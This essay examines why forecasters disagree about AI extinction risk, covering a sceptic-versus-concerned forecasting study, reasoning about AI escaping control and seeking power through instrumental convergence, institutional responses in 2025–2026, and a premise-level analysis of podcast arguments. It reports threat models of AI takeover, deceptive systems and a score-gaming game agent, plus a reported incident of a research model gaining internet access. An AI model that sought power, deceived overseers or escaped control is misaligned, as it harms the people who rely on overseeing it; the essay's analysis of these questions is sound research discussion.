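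The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a different kind of risk, has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave annual risks of death from nuclear war that differed tenfold. A historical record therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, but it probably does limit disagreement, since a tenfold difference is far smaller than the one between the two camps over AI.

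### Default success and default failure

A reference class gives a starting point, but participants also had to imagine how a catastrophe would unfold. Teshi, a member of the concerned group, distinguished "default success" reasoning, in which humanity survives unless a series of things goes wrong, from "default failure" reasoning, in which humanity dies out unless a series of things goes right.

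Suppose disaster takes four steps: AI far surpasses people this century, acquires dangerous goals, escapes control and manages to kill everyone. If each step has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

Now suppose that survival depends on four conditions, such as researchers learning to control what AI wants and every developer using their method. If each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of disaster is

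1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.185, or about 19%

These numbers are illustrative and come from neither camp, but they are close to the final medians of 0.12% and 20%. Neither forecaster has to hold an extreme opinion about any one step. The second is 95% confident at every step, and their estimate is still more than 100 times the first forecaster's.

In one of the two calculations, a single success anywhere along the way prevents disaster, while in the other a single failure causes it. With four independent safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 1 in 160,000 if all four must fail and about 19% if any one failure is enough. People who agree on how reliable each safeguard is could therefore still disagree enormously about the danger.

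Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other camp was over the long chain of events needed for extinction. Blake thought an almost infinite number of futures was possible, but that worried people found catastrophes much easier to imagine than harmless futures. Wesley also saw many possible futures, but thought very few of them left humans alive.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. An AI that has far surpassed people would find it easier to escape their control, so later steps become more likely once the first has happened. Similarly, a world that has met some of the conditions for survival is probably careful or lucky enough to meet the others. The table compares the result of multiplying each step's chance considered alone with the result of multiplying conditional chances, again using illustrative numbers.

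| | Disaster needs four steps | Survival needs four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each, considered alone | 20% | 95% |
| Chance of each later one, given the earlier ones | 60% | 99% |
| Risk if the forecaster multiplies the chances considered alone | 0.16% | 18.5% |
| Risk if the forecaster multiplies the conditional chances | 4.3% | 7.8% |

Ignoring the links between steps makes the first estimate much too low and the second much too high. In this example, correcting the mistake reduces a 116-fold difference to less than twofold. Teshi's sketch of the sceptics' reasoning multiplies the chance of each step considered alone, but it was a rough paraphrase. Nothing in the study shows that either camp made this mistake.

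The number of steps can also distort an estimate. Claire, a sceptic who saw many steps between now and extinction, put the risk at one in a billion, which is about what thirteen steps at 20% each would give. Dividing a step into smaller ones should leave the overall probability unchanged, because each smaller step is more likely than the whole. But someone who keeps assigning 20% to each step will reach a tiny estimate if they list enough of them.

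Which default seems natural to a person probably depends partly on whether they think the world is generally robust or fragile, and partly on what goals they expect AI to have. Some sceptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals and that killing people would help achieve only a small share of them. The concerned thought it would help achieve most of them, since humans might interfere with an AI or occupy resources it could use. Someone who accepts this version of instrumental convergence has a technical reason to treat disaster as the default, whatever they think about the world in general.

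### Trust in theory, trust in base rates

The camps also disagreed about method. The sceptics generally trusted base rates, meaning how often something has happened in a reference class, more than arguments with several theoretical steps. Blake told Wesley that reality usually overwhelms theory, unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus was very suspicious of thought experiments after discussing them at college, and doubted that the two camps could settle the matter. Stella, from the concerned group, summed up the sceptics' position by treating the arguments themselves as a reference class: long lines of reasoning that use vague concepts and lack direct evidence are often wrong.

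Wesley thought base rates were less useful for AI than for most subjects and preferred to argue from features of AI itself. Wesley also denied that the case for danger was long or convoluted, arguing that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

Each camp knew its preferred method could fail. The concerned knew that people had often predicted huge social changes from technologies that turned out to matter little, and the sceptics knew that large changes sometimes happen quickly. They differed in which method they relied on when the two conflicted.

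Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement goes beyond AI. But as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected, people concerned about AI risk may be making an unjustified exception for AI if they trust long arguments about it but not about other subjects.

Another reader offered a more charitable explanation. Nobody has ever built an AI more capable than people, a technology able to kill everyone, or supply chains so automated that they could run without humans. A sceptic can point to this record, while anyone who expects the future to differ needs a theory, however they usually reason.

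Another commenter accepted this explanation but denied that it helps the concerned. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that forecasters get no credit for defending a difficult position well. The commenter added that a good argument should have moved people with strong forecasting records to at least 1% or 2%. This last point is weaker, because moving from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten, and the participants mostly exchanged opinions and arguments that the sceptics had already heard.

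The objection also applies less to the sceptics than to the concerned group. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who had earned their records mainly on geopolitical questions. In Tetlock's research, forecasters who did well on such questions tended to consider base rates, so the sceptics probably had this habit before they thought much about AI. There is no comparable evidence that the concerned group trusted long arguments before they worried about AI.

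The coronavirus pandemic provides some evidence from outside AI. On 3 March 2020, in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes at length, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic if the trend continued. Base-raters acknowledged the growth but thought the worst outcomes unlikely, because the world is hard to model and usually changes slowly. Cowen was unsure who was right but becoming more worried.

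The resemblance to the AI debate suggests that the two habits exist independently of it. But Cowen described schools of thought and did not follow individuals, so we don't know whether the growthers of 2020 became the people most worried about AI. Extending a growth curve is also simpler than predicting an AI's goals. And the AI Futures Project chose the case after everyone knew the outcome, though it also mentions an opposite example, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

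A better test would ask members of both camps to judge several unrelated disputes in which a long argument conflicts with the historical record. Some arguments should reach alarming conclusions and others reassuring ones. If the concerned trusted both kinds, the camps would seem to differ in their general method of reasoning. If they trusted only the alarming ones, a general expectation of danger would be a better explanation. If they trusted only arguments about AI, the charge of special pleading would look much stronger. Rosenberg and colleagues list a version of this test among their ideas for future research, and also suggest studying whether people who trust theory more forecast more accurately.

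The contrast between theory and history is only partial, though. People concerned about AI risk use history when they cite extinct mammals, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects cases in which patterns like those feared from superintelligence have already caused serious harm. Sceptics also need a theory to explain why past technologies are a guide to AI.

### Two published views of history

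*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* develop these starting points at length. A year after both appeared, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the history of electricity. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Computers and the internet also took decades to have their full effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

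Their explanation divides AI progress into four stages: inventing new methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough removes only some of the delay. This is itself a theoretical argument with several steps, although it draws on many past cases.

The AI Futures Project doesn't dispute the history of the dynamo, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow and careful adoption, citing hospitals, where a tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project responds with a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. In its view, the most aggressive users determine the pace, and the most important of them are governments, armed forces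 and the AI companies themselves. A company that uses its own models for AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

The two sides also use different comparisons to judge how fast a machine can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The cars are the better guide if future AI needs as much experience as today's systems do, and the teenagers are if it learns as efficiently as people, so the choice of comparison depends almost entirely on a technical question.

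They disagree about the comparison with other species for a similar reason. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. They think what matters is the power to change one's surroundings, which humans owe to their tools. People today have roughly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate. On this view, AI is the latest tool to add to human power, and the extinction of other mammals is weak evidence about its effects. The AI Futures Project replies that although nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, so a scale that is vague in close cases can still be useful in extreme ones.

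This reply defends the idea of superintelligence better than it defends the comparison with extinct mammals, because an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still lack any aim that conflicts with theirs. But Narayanan and Kapoor's historical argument also has a gap. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they move from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI belongs with past technologies. Effects could be gradual at first and then speed up. *AI 2027* also predicts continuous progress rather than a sudden jump, but it expects that progress to become extremely steep.

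In July 2025, several authors from the two sides attended a workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and they were surprised to find none. In a joint statement later published in Asterisk, they agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if anyone builds and deploys such a system within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all.

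They disagree about whether that will happen. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to take much longer because they think developers can't produce it in the laboratory and will need slow feedback from real use. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which suggests that both were too cautious on this point but doesn't clearly favour either view of history.

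Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can find a middle ground. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the two views rest on such different ideas of cause and effect that mixing them risks inconsistency. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. However, a reader can consistently give one view a 70% chance of being right and the other 30% without mixing them. That reader's estimate of the risk would fall between those of the two views.

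The same guide contains evidence for separating predictions about technology from predictions about its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate but report that he conceded his predictions about society had mostly gone in the wrong direction. One forecaster's record can't prove much, but it illustrates how someone can predict AI progress well and still misjudge how the world will respond.

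Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about electricity, they need a further argument to justify their low concern about catastrophe. They explain in the guide that their economic and safety cases are largely separate, and that a reader can accept either without the other. The economic case is about slow adoption. The safety case is mainly that people can control AI systems without first working out how to give them the right goals, and that controlling them doesn't seem especially hard. Someone could therefore accept their whole account of electricity and still fear a system that escapes from a laboratory.

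Developments in AI could also change their view of history. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special adaptation in 2025 or 2026. The joint statement treats strong AGI within a decade as proof that the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that this won't happen comes largely from how earlier technologies developed, so a technical surprise could lead them to abandon the belief that history is a good guide to AI.

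## What does each side believe about human motives and institutions?

If AI changes the world slowly, people will have more time to notice its dangers, but how they use it depends on their motives and institutions. In *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), the economist Thomas Sowell argued that beliefs about human nature lie beneath the most lasting political disputes. He began with the puzzle that "the same familiar faces" keep opposing each other, even on unrelated issues (quoted in Stewart, 1987, *Book Review*). If background beliefs explain the disagreement over AI risk, sceptics and the concerned should also disagree on unrelated issues.

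### Two visions of human nature

According to the Hoover Institution, where Sowell works, human nature is selfish and unchanging in the constrained vision, while in the unconstrained vision it is malleable and people can become far better than they are. The economist Bryan Caplan, in his critical essay *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions*, explains that people with the constrained vision rely on incentives to produce good behaviour. Caplan also reports Sowell's claim that nearly all political thinkers, including ordinary people with political opinions, hold one vision or the other.

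Sowell prefers the constrained vision. In his lecture *Endangered Freedom*, he said that the unconstrained vision treats every social evil as curable once people know its causes and have the will to act, and that such cures usually make matters worse.

The constrained vision could support either side of the debate over AI risk. Selfish companies will risk other people's lives for enough money, which is a reason to worry. But selfish people also want to stay alive, and anyone who distrusts grand theories will distrust theories that AI will end the world. A forecaster can't estimate the risk from Sowell's distinction alone, and also has to judge which of these considerations is stronger.

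In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applies Sowell's terms to technology, including AI. He says that he holds the constrained vision and lists the unconstrained one among his enemies. He praises markets because they work even when people are not well intentioned. On AI, however, he expects an "intelligence takeoff" and says that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

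Andreessen denies being a utopian but believes that more technology can solve any material problem, which sounds much like the faith in cures that Sowell criticises. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* says that he states the limits of central control properly but invites doubt by quoting the Futurist Manifesto of 1909. The economist Arnold Kling points out at Econlib that Sowell would class even libertarian anarchy as unconstrained, because it assumes that people would get along without a state. Andreessen is not an anarchist, since he wants a strong national defence, but Kling's example shows that hostility to government doesn't by itself make someone's vision constrained.

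The acronym TESCREAL groups Andreessen with many of the people he opposes. The scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres coined it for a bundle of ideologies common in the AI community. These include transhumanism, the idea that people can transcend their biological limits, as well as effective altruism and longtermism, which have influenced many people who fear AI. Prospect reports that Andreessen has embraced the label. People can therefore share high hopes for what humanity might become and still disagree about whether AI will destroy it.

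The typical arguments of the two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration don't match Sowell's visions neatly either.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Closer to the constrained vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does competition override caution? | Often | Less often | Concerned |
| Should a long theoretical argument outweigh experience? | Sometimes | Rarely | Sceptics |
| Will people act together against a common danger? | Doubtful | Probably | Concerned |
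| Can training give a mind good values? | Very hard | Likely enough | Concerned, if the vision applies to machines |

Sowell's critics have found similar mixtures elsewhere. The American Conservative objects that the two visions explain little of contemporary politics, citing the invasion of Iraq, which many conservatives supported although remaking a foreign society is a thoroughly unconstrained project. AI may be producing new mixtures. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* describes the dilemmas AI creates for free-market supporters such as Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser who says he opposes almost all AI regulation.

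Sowell's thesis is also hard to test by looking at what people say. In a passage Kling quotes at Econlib, Sowell writes that a vision can affect people's decisions without their being aware of it. A forecaster could therefore argue only about computer chips while relying on a view of human nature. Unless researchers measure that view separately, they can't tell this forecaster apart from one who is thinking only about chips.

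### Will people protect themselves?

In the closing survey of the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their main disagreement with the other camp. Blake, a sceptic, said it was how humanity would react to AI, and credited people with "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned participants seemed to. Some other sceptics also named society's response. None of the concerned participants named policy as their main disagreement.

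Almost everyone wants to survive, so the important word in Blake's answer is "collective". Riley, one of the concerned, argued that a company will accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it has a much larger chance of becoming rich, because it keeps the reward while everyone shares the risk. Suppose that 20 companies each run an independent 1% risk. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

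1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

Each company might think its own gamble is reasonable. Riley's argument doesn't require people to be wicked or suicidal, and it allows for an exception if the companies find a way to coordinate. So Blake and Riley could agree about what individuals want and still disagree about whether institutions can turn those wishes into joint restraint.

Several sceptics thought that harm from AI would prompt this restraint. James compared humanity to an immune system in which people are the killer cells and some AI systems search for others that have gone wrong. On this view, an AI doing something bad does not by itself raise the estimated probability of extinction, because people would respond. After seeing governments react to ChatGPT and GPT-4, Kim, another sceptic, became more confident that they would regulate AI.

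The concerned pointed to earlier dangers. Riley said that the world came very close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, that nuclear weapons spread despite efforts to stop them, and that governments responded badly to climate change. In Riley's experience, regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. A sceptic could answer that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A moderator, talking to one of the concerned, said that cautious regulators have held back self-driving cars. These are background beliefs because the evidence for them comes from outside AI.

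However, faith in institutions doesn't seem to explain Blake's own low estimate. On a call with Wesley, who is in the concerned camp, Blake said that current safeguards looked insufficient and better ones might not arrive in time. Blake expected the effort to be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley couldn't see how anyone could believe this and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake's belief in a vast number of possible futures was the reason, and Blake agreed that this might be fair.

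The sceptics also gave a higher probability than the concerned (20.4% against 4%) to people building powerful AI but not using it widely. The question included cases in which AI was too expensive to deploy, so the difference may not reflect greater trust in human restraint.

We can estimate how much this belief matters by swapping it between the camps. Since both camps thought powerful AI about 90% likely by 2100, the chance that it goes largely unused, if it exists, is about 23% for the sceptics and 4.5% for the concerned. If catastrophe can happen only in the remaining cases, adopting the other camp's figure would lower the concerned camp's final risk estimate from 20% to about 16% and raise the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.15%. The estimates would still differ more than a hundredfold, so this rough calculation suggests that expectations about deployment explain very little of the gap.

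### Three people who changed their minds about policy

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave society's response as a reason. The table shows how much each lowered their estimate and the likelihood ratio against catastrophe that would produce the same change.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Reason | Implied likelihood ratio against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
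| 60% | 30% | Public concern, which made a slowdown more likely | 3.5 |
| 25% | 20% | Important people took the risk more seriously than expected | 1.3 |
| 21% | 18% | More thought about likely regulation in the EU and the US | 1.2 |

These changes took place within two months. At least two of the concerned treated the adequacy of the response as a factual question and revised their answers when the facts surprised them. If the concerned had a fixed belief that institutions fail, a few weeks of news should have made no difference, because they could have dismissed each statement or hearing as talk. The person who had expected influential people to take AI seriously, and then saw them do so even more than expected, behaved much as a Bayesian should.

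The third person, by contrast, had mostly left regulation out of the original estimate and lowered the estimate after thinking the matter through. This corrected an omission and doesn't tell us how the person would respond to new evidence. The person who went from 60% to 30% also said that policy was only part of the reason.

A general belief about institutions may have stayed the same through all three changes. Someone who believes that governments act only when the public is frightened can see the public become frightened and expect more action on AI without changing that belief. So the changes show that these people's expectations about AI policy were open to evidence, but they don't show that their wider beliefs were.

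The updates were also small compared with the distance between the camps. To get from 30% to the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, the first person would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 350. All eleven of the concerned and six of the eleven sceptics said they would be less worried if the United States adopted a package of AI regulation by 2030, while the other five sceptics would not change their estimates. Yet for the median pair of participants, learning whether the package was adopted would remove only 0.05% of the distance between them.

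James also described a "warning paradox". People who worry about AI work to make it safer, so their high estimates of the risk were one reason for James's low one. James suggested that sceptics' complacency might likewise give the concerned more reason to worry. This can't justify a lasting difference in estimates, because everyone was estimating the same final outcome and should have allowed for everyone else's efforts. Worry may not even reduce the danger. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who feared AI have so far only accelerated its development.

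### Does almost any goal lead to power?

People also disagree about the motives of machines. Some argue that humans seek status, territory and control because ancestors who did so left more descendants. AI systems have no such ancestry, so a very intelligent system need not want power or even survival. On this view, people who fear an AI takeover are projecting their own instincts onto a machine.

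Some sceptics reasoned similarly. Gus said that AI might have the motives attributed to it in arguments for extinction risk, but that we have no reason to assume it does. Eve wrote that language models are models of language, not humanlike schemers pursuing their own ends.

People concerned about AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume any inherited drive. Vincent imagined a system whose only goal is to add money to a bank account. It might remove people who could interfere, and might keep others only until they were no longer useful. Such a system would seek power because power helps with the task. The argument from evolution is therefore a good reply to the claim that an AI would enjoy domination, but not to the claim that domination would be useful to it.

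The argument also depends on nothing in an AI's development resembling natural selection. But training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, so it could favour systems that gather resources if doing so often helps them succeed. This reply applies whether developers build in such aims or the aims emerge unplanned.

Stella, from the concerned camp, argued that even an AI with a limited goal can have reasons to seek power, and that it is hard to write limits that prevent this. A system that needs only £1,000 has no obvious use for the whole economy, but it might take extra resources to make success more certain. Stella also expected somebody to eventually give a highly intelligent system an unlimited goal, and doubted that AI systems made safe by restricting what they can do could stop it.

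Blake used cockroaches to illustrate the sceptics' point that few goals require anyone's extinction. People kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody has tried to kill every cockroach on Earth. Flint asked why an AI should be relentlessly hostile when it could dominate people, or even cooperate with them on unequal terms.

Wesley answered by comparing AI to aliens far more intelligent than us who arrive on Earth, breathe carbon dioxide and find oxygen poisonous. They could kill everyone by changing the atmosphere, without hating anyone. Riley thought an AI willing to kill most people would probably not take care to spare the rest. Cockroaches survive partly because they are hard to exterminate and do well in human houses, so Blake's comparison depends on people being similarly hard to get rid of.

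Sceptics also argued that violence and deception take effort and carry risks. Ash observed that predators choose their targets carefully because attacking is dangerous and uses energy. Blake said that an AI need not defeat humanity to use it. Dean, another sceptic, thought that people would notice if systems below superhuman level tried to deceive them, and that deceptive systems would perform worse because lying takes resources. To illustrate how badly power-seeking might work out, Dean mentioned programs that learn to stand still in the game Mario because this satisfies a poorly written score.

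How difficult and risky violence is depends on how evenly the two sides are matched. Riley expected that a very advanced technological civilisation could kill everyone easily and with few resources, and that perhaps even its equivalent of a small laboratory could do so. Ash's example of predators is a good guide if AI systems remain roughly as powerful as the people and other systems around them. Stella conceded that this might happen if progress were smooth, because many AI systems of similar ability could then have reasons to preserve the existing order and stop any one of them from seizing control. This disagreement appears to be about motives, but it is also partly about how evenly AI progress spreads.

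### Would an AI trained on human data learn human values?

One sceptic expected a vastly superhuman AI to take power and would usually have been upset if it did not. This person gave a low estimate of the risk because they expected such an AI to have at least somewhat humane values. It would have learned from human data, with goals and restrictions chosen by people, and would descend from earlier systems developed in the same way.

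Stella doubted that copying human behaviour produces a human mind. A person can learn to predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Similarly, a model might imitate people accurately in familiar situations while working quite differently inside, and then behave unexpectedly in new ones.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that training on human data will work too well. It argues that the behaviour researchers call misalignment is a normal part of human exchange, and that language models learn and reproduce it. It also denies that humanity has a coherent set of interests for AI to serve, since people constantly favour some groups at the expense of others. When a technology increases people's power faster than their collective control over it, locally sensible choices can be destructive globally. This view resembles Sowell's constrained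 vision, but leads to fear of AI rather than Andreessen's optimism.

The argument from evolution and the argument from human data are hard to combine. If the desire for power is a human trait, a model trained on what humans write might acquire it. A sceptic who uses both arguments needs to explain why training would pass on people's kindness but not their ambition. The sceptic could say that developers reward kindness and punish ambition, which people can investigate without settling what human nature is like.

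Flawed motives need not lead to disaster if institutions can contain them, as people with the constrained vision have long argued about human beings. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models played human characters with traumas, fears and ambitions. Constitutional rules and mediated discussion were very effective at aligning the simulated societies. The paper concludes that power-seeking AI may be a new form of the old problem of building cooperation that survives its participants' flaws. But the models were playing people, so the result is weak evidence about agents with less familiar aims or enough power to ignore the constitution, which are the cases the concerned fear most.

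Even if machines were benign, people would still pose a danger. Michael Nielsen argues that the basic problem is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, together with easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. If he is right, making AI obedient would make beliefs about human motives more important, because an obedient system does what its owner wants.

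### What accounts of existential risk leave unsaid

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the background assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, 81 peer-reviewed publications remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they examined described AI in human terms, often as a rival in a contest. Some tied the danger to consciousness or self-awareness. One paper predicted that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few discussed infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or what people might do in response at length. Bareis and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend less effort on the worst possible outcome and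 more on how AI is already built into society.

This supports the sceptics' complaint that accounts of catastrophe treat technology in isolation. It also fits the case of the concerned participant who had left regulation out of the original estimate. But it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a system, such as the bank-account one, to be conscious or to fear death. Even if some authors argue badly for a conclusion, others may have argued for it well.

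Bareis and colleagues excluded blogs, books and other work without peer review, although they acknowledge that such work dominates this debate. They may therefore have missed some of the strongest arguments as well as some of the weakest. They also set out to find omissions and problems in accounts of existential risk, but did not examine sceptical papers in the same way. Sceptics make tacit assumptions too, such as that people will keep the ability to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, identify the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" as one of three common sceptical arguments.

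Bareis and colleagues also seem to misclassify Andreessen, who treats existential risk as a slogan used to demoralise people. They write that the ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance have helped bring the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking. Sorting people by their enthusiasm for powerful AI can group those who fear it with those who mock that fear.

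### Laws and pauses as evidence

Events in 2025 and 2026 partly test beliefs about institutions. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

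A sceptic can point out that two states passed these laws before AI had caused any great disaster, whereas Riley expects regulation to come years late. Someone concerned about AI risk can reply that the laws mainly require companies to describe their precautions and report failures, and that a $1 million fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for New York's rules. A sceptic might also find new laws unreassuring. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the case for legislating. If so, a new law may show only that politicians are nervous. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think people can keep control of AI without drastic policy, so anyone who agrees with them need not be alarmed by weak laws.

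Companies have also provided evidence for both camps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This is close to James's prediction that people would react when something went wrong. But the company chose when to stop and when to restart, and the pause lasted eleven days. In 2023, the median sceptic said that even an enforced international pause of at least six months would lower their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09%.

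In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a public statement that cites this decision and accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Riley would expect competition to produce this result, and would find it telling because Anthropic has been unusually vocal about the danger. A sceptic can answer that a promise to pause alone would never have protected anyone while rivals continued, so dropping it changes little.

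President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He also said that AI's bad elements needed careful management. People concerned about AI risk can take the first remark as proof that the government best placed to restrain the leading companies doesn't intend to restrain them. A sceptic can cite the second remark, or note that California and New York acted anyway.

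Each camp can fit these events to its own view because neither said beforehand how much response would be enough. The belief that institutions cope, if clumsily, and the belief that they fall short both predict modest laws, brief pauses and broken promises. If someone considers this mixture about equally likely under either belief, it should change their view very little.

An eleven-day pause after a limited failure is too small an event to decide between James's immune-system view and Riley's view of competition. A better test would specify the danger and the response in advance. James's view would be hard to defend if an AI caused serious harm and developers carried on as before, and Riley's would be if a leading company stopped for many months, at great cost, while its rivals continued.

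## Where do opposing arguments divide when taken apart premise by premise?

People who reach opposite conclusions about AI may disagree about what is true, what causes what, or what matters. If they disagree about what matters, new facts about AI or history probably won't settle it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks recorded arguments into their premises to find out which kind of disagreement is most common. It uses the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often run for two or three hours, which gives guests time to explain their reasons. The revised version of September 2026 covers episodes 1 to 493, except two that were unavailable.

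These guests are not a representative sample of informed opinion. A single host chose them, and in the first version of the study about 88% of those who discussed AI risk were men. They were also defending their views in public, and the arguments they gave may not be the ones that convinced them. The interviews began in 2018, so a comparison can pair a remark made before ChatGPT with one made years later.

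### From a conversation to a list of premises

Koçak and colleagues divide premises into five types.

| Type | What it asserts | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Well-behaved AI systems can stop rogue ones |
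| Definitional | What a word covers | A claim that nobody can test is not science |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Human company is better than a machine's |

Language models from DeepSeek and Anthropic each summarised what a guest had said about AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked the summaries against the transcript and combined them. The three models then extracted each conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones that the argument needed. The median argument had five premises.

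Two doctoral students checked 200 of these arguments, drawn from 30 summaries. They found no invented content and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they compared the arguments with model-written summaries rather than the original conversations, and they had already reviewed an earlier set of arguments from the same 30 summaries.

The models next labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. The 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk make 9,222 possible pairs. The researchers excluded 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, which left 9,182 to compare.

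The models checked whether one speaker could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair, and classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as inconsistent. They then identified the premises that clashed and checked whether each clash would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A clash that did not depend on any other counted as a root disagreement.

The human check did not cover these comparisons, so confidence in them depends mainly on how well the models agreed. All three agreed 86% of the time on whether a pair conflicted. The DeepSeek and Anthropic models chose exactly the same premises as the source of the conflict only 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time.

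### Few of the roots are about values

Guests make many more factual claims than value judgments, so a raw count of disagreements would be misleading. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each type's share of the root disagreements with a base rate, its average share of all the premises in the two arguments. If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two figures would match.

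| Type of premise | Existential risk: roots | Base rate | Jobs: roots | Base rate | Companionship: roots | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.7% | 37.8% | 29.0% | 42.3% | 24.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% | 6.9% | 34.2% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% | 29.6% | 25.7% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 4.1% |

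On existential risk, causal premises and forecasts make up 39% of the premises but about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Guests disagreed about facts half as often as expected from how common factual premises were, and also disagreed less than expected about values.

Clashes over values made up 16% of all clashes on existential risk, almost exactly their base rate, but they often depended on another disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about whether it is right to keep building more capable AI only because one of them thinks it could kill everyone. If they agreed about the danger, their moral disagreement would disappear too.

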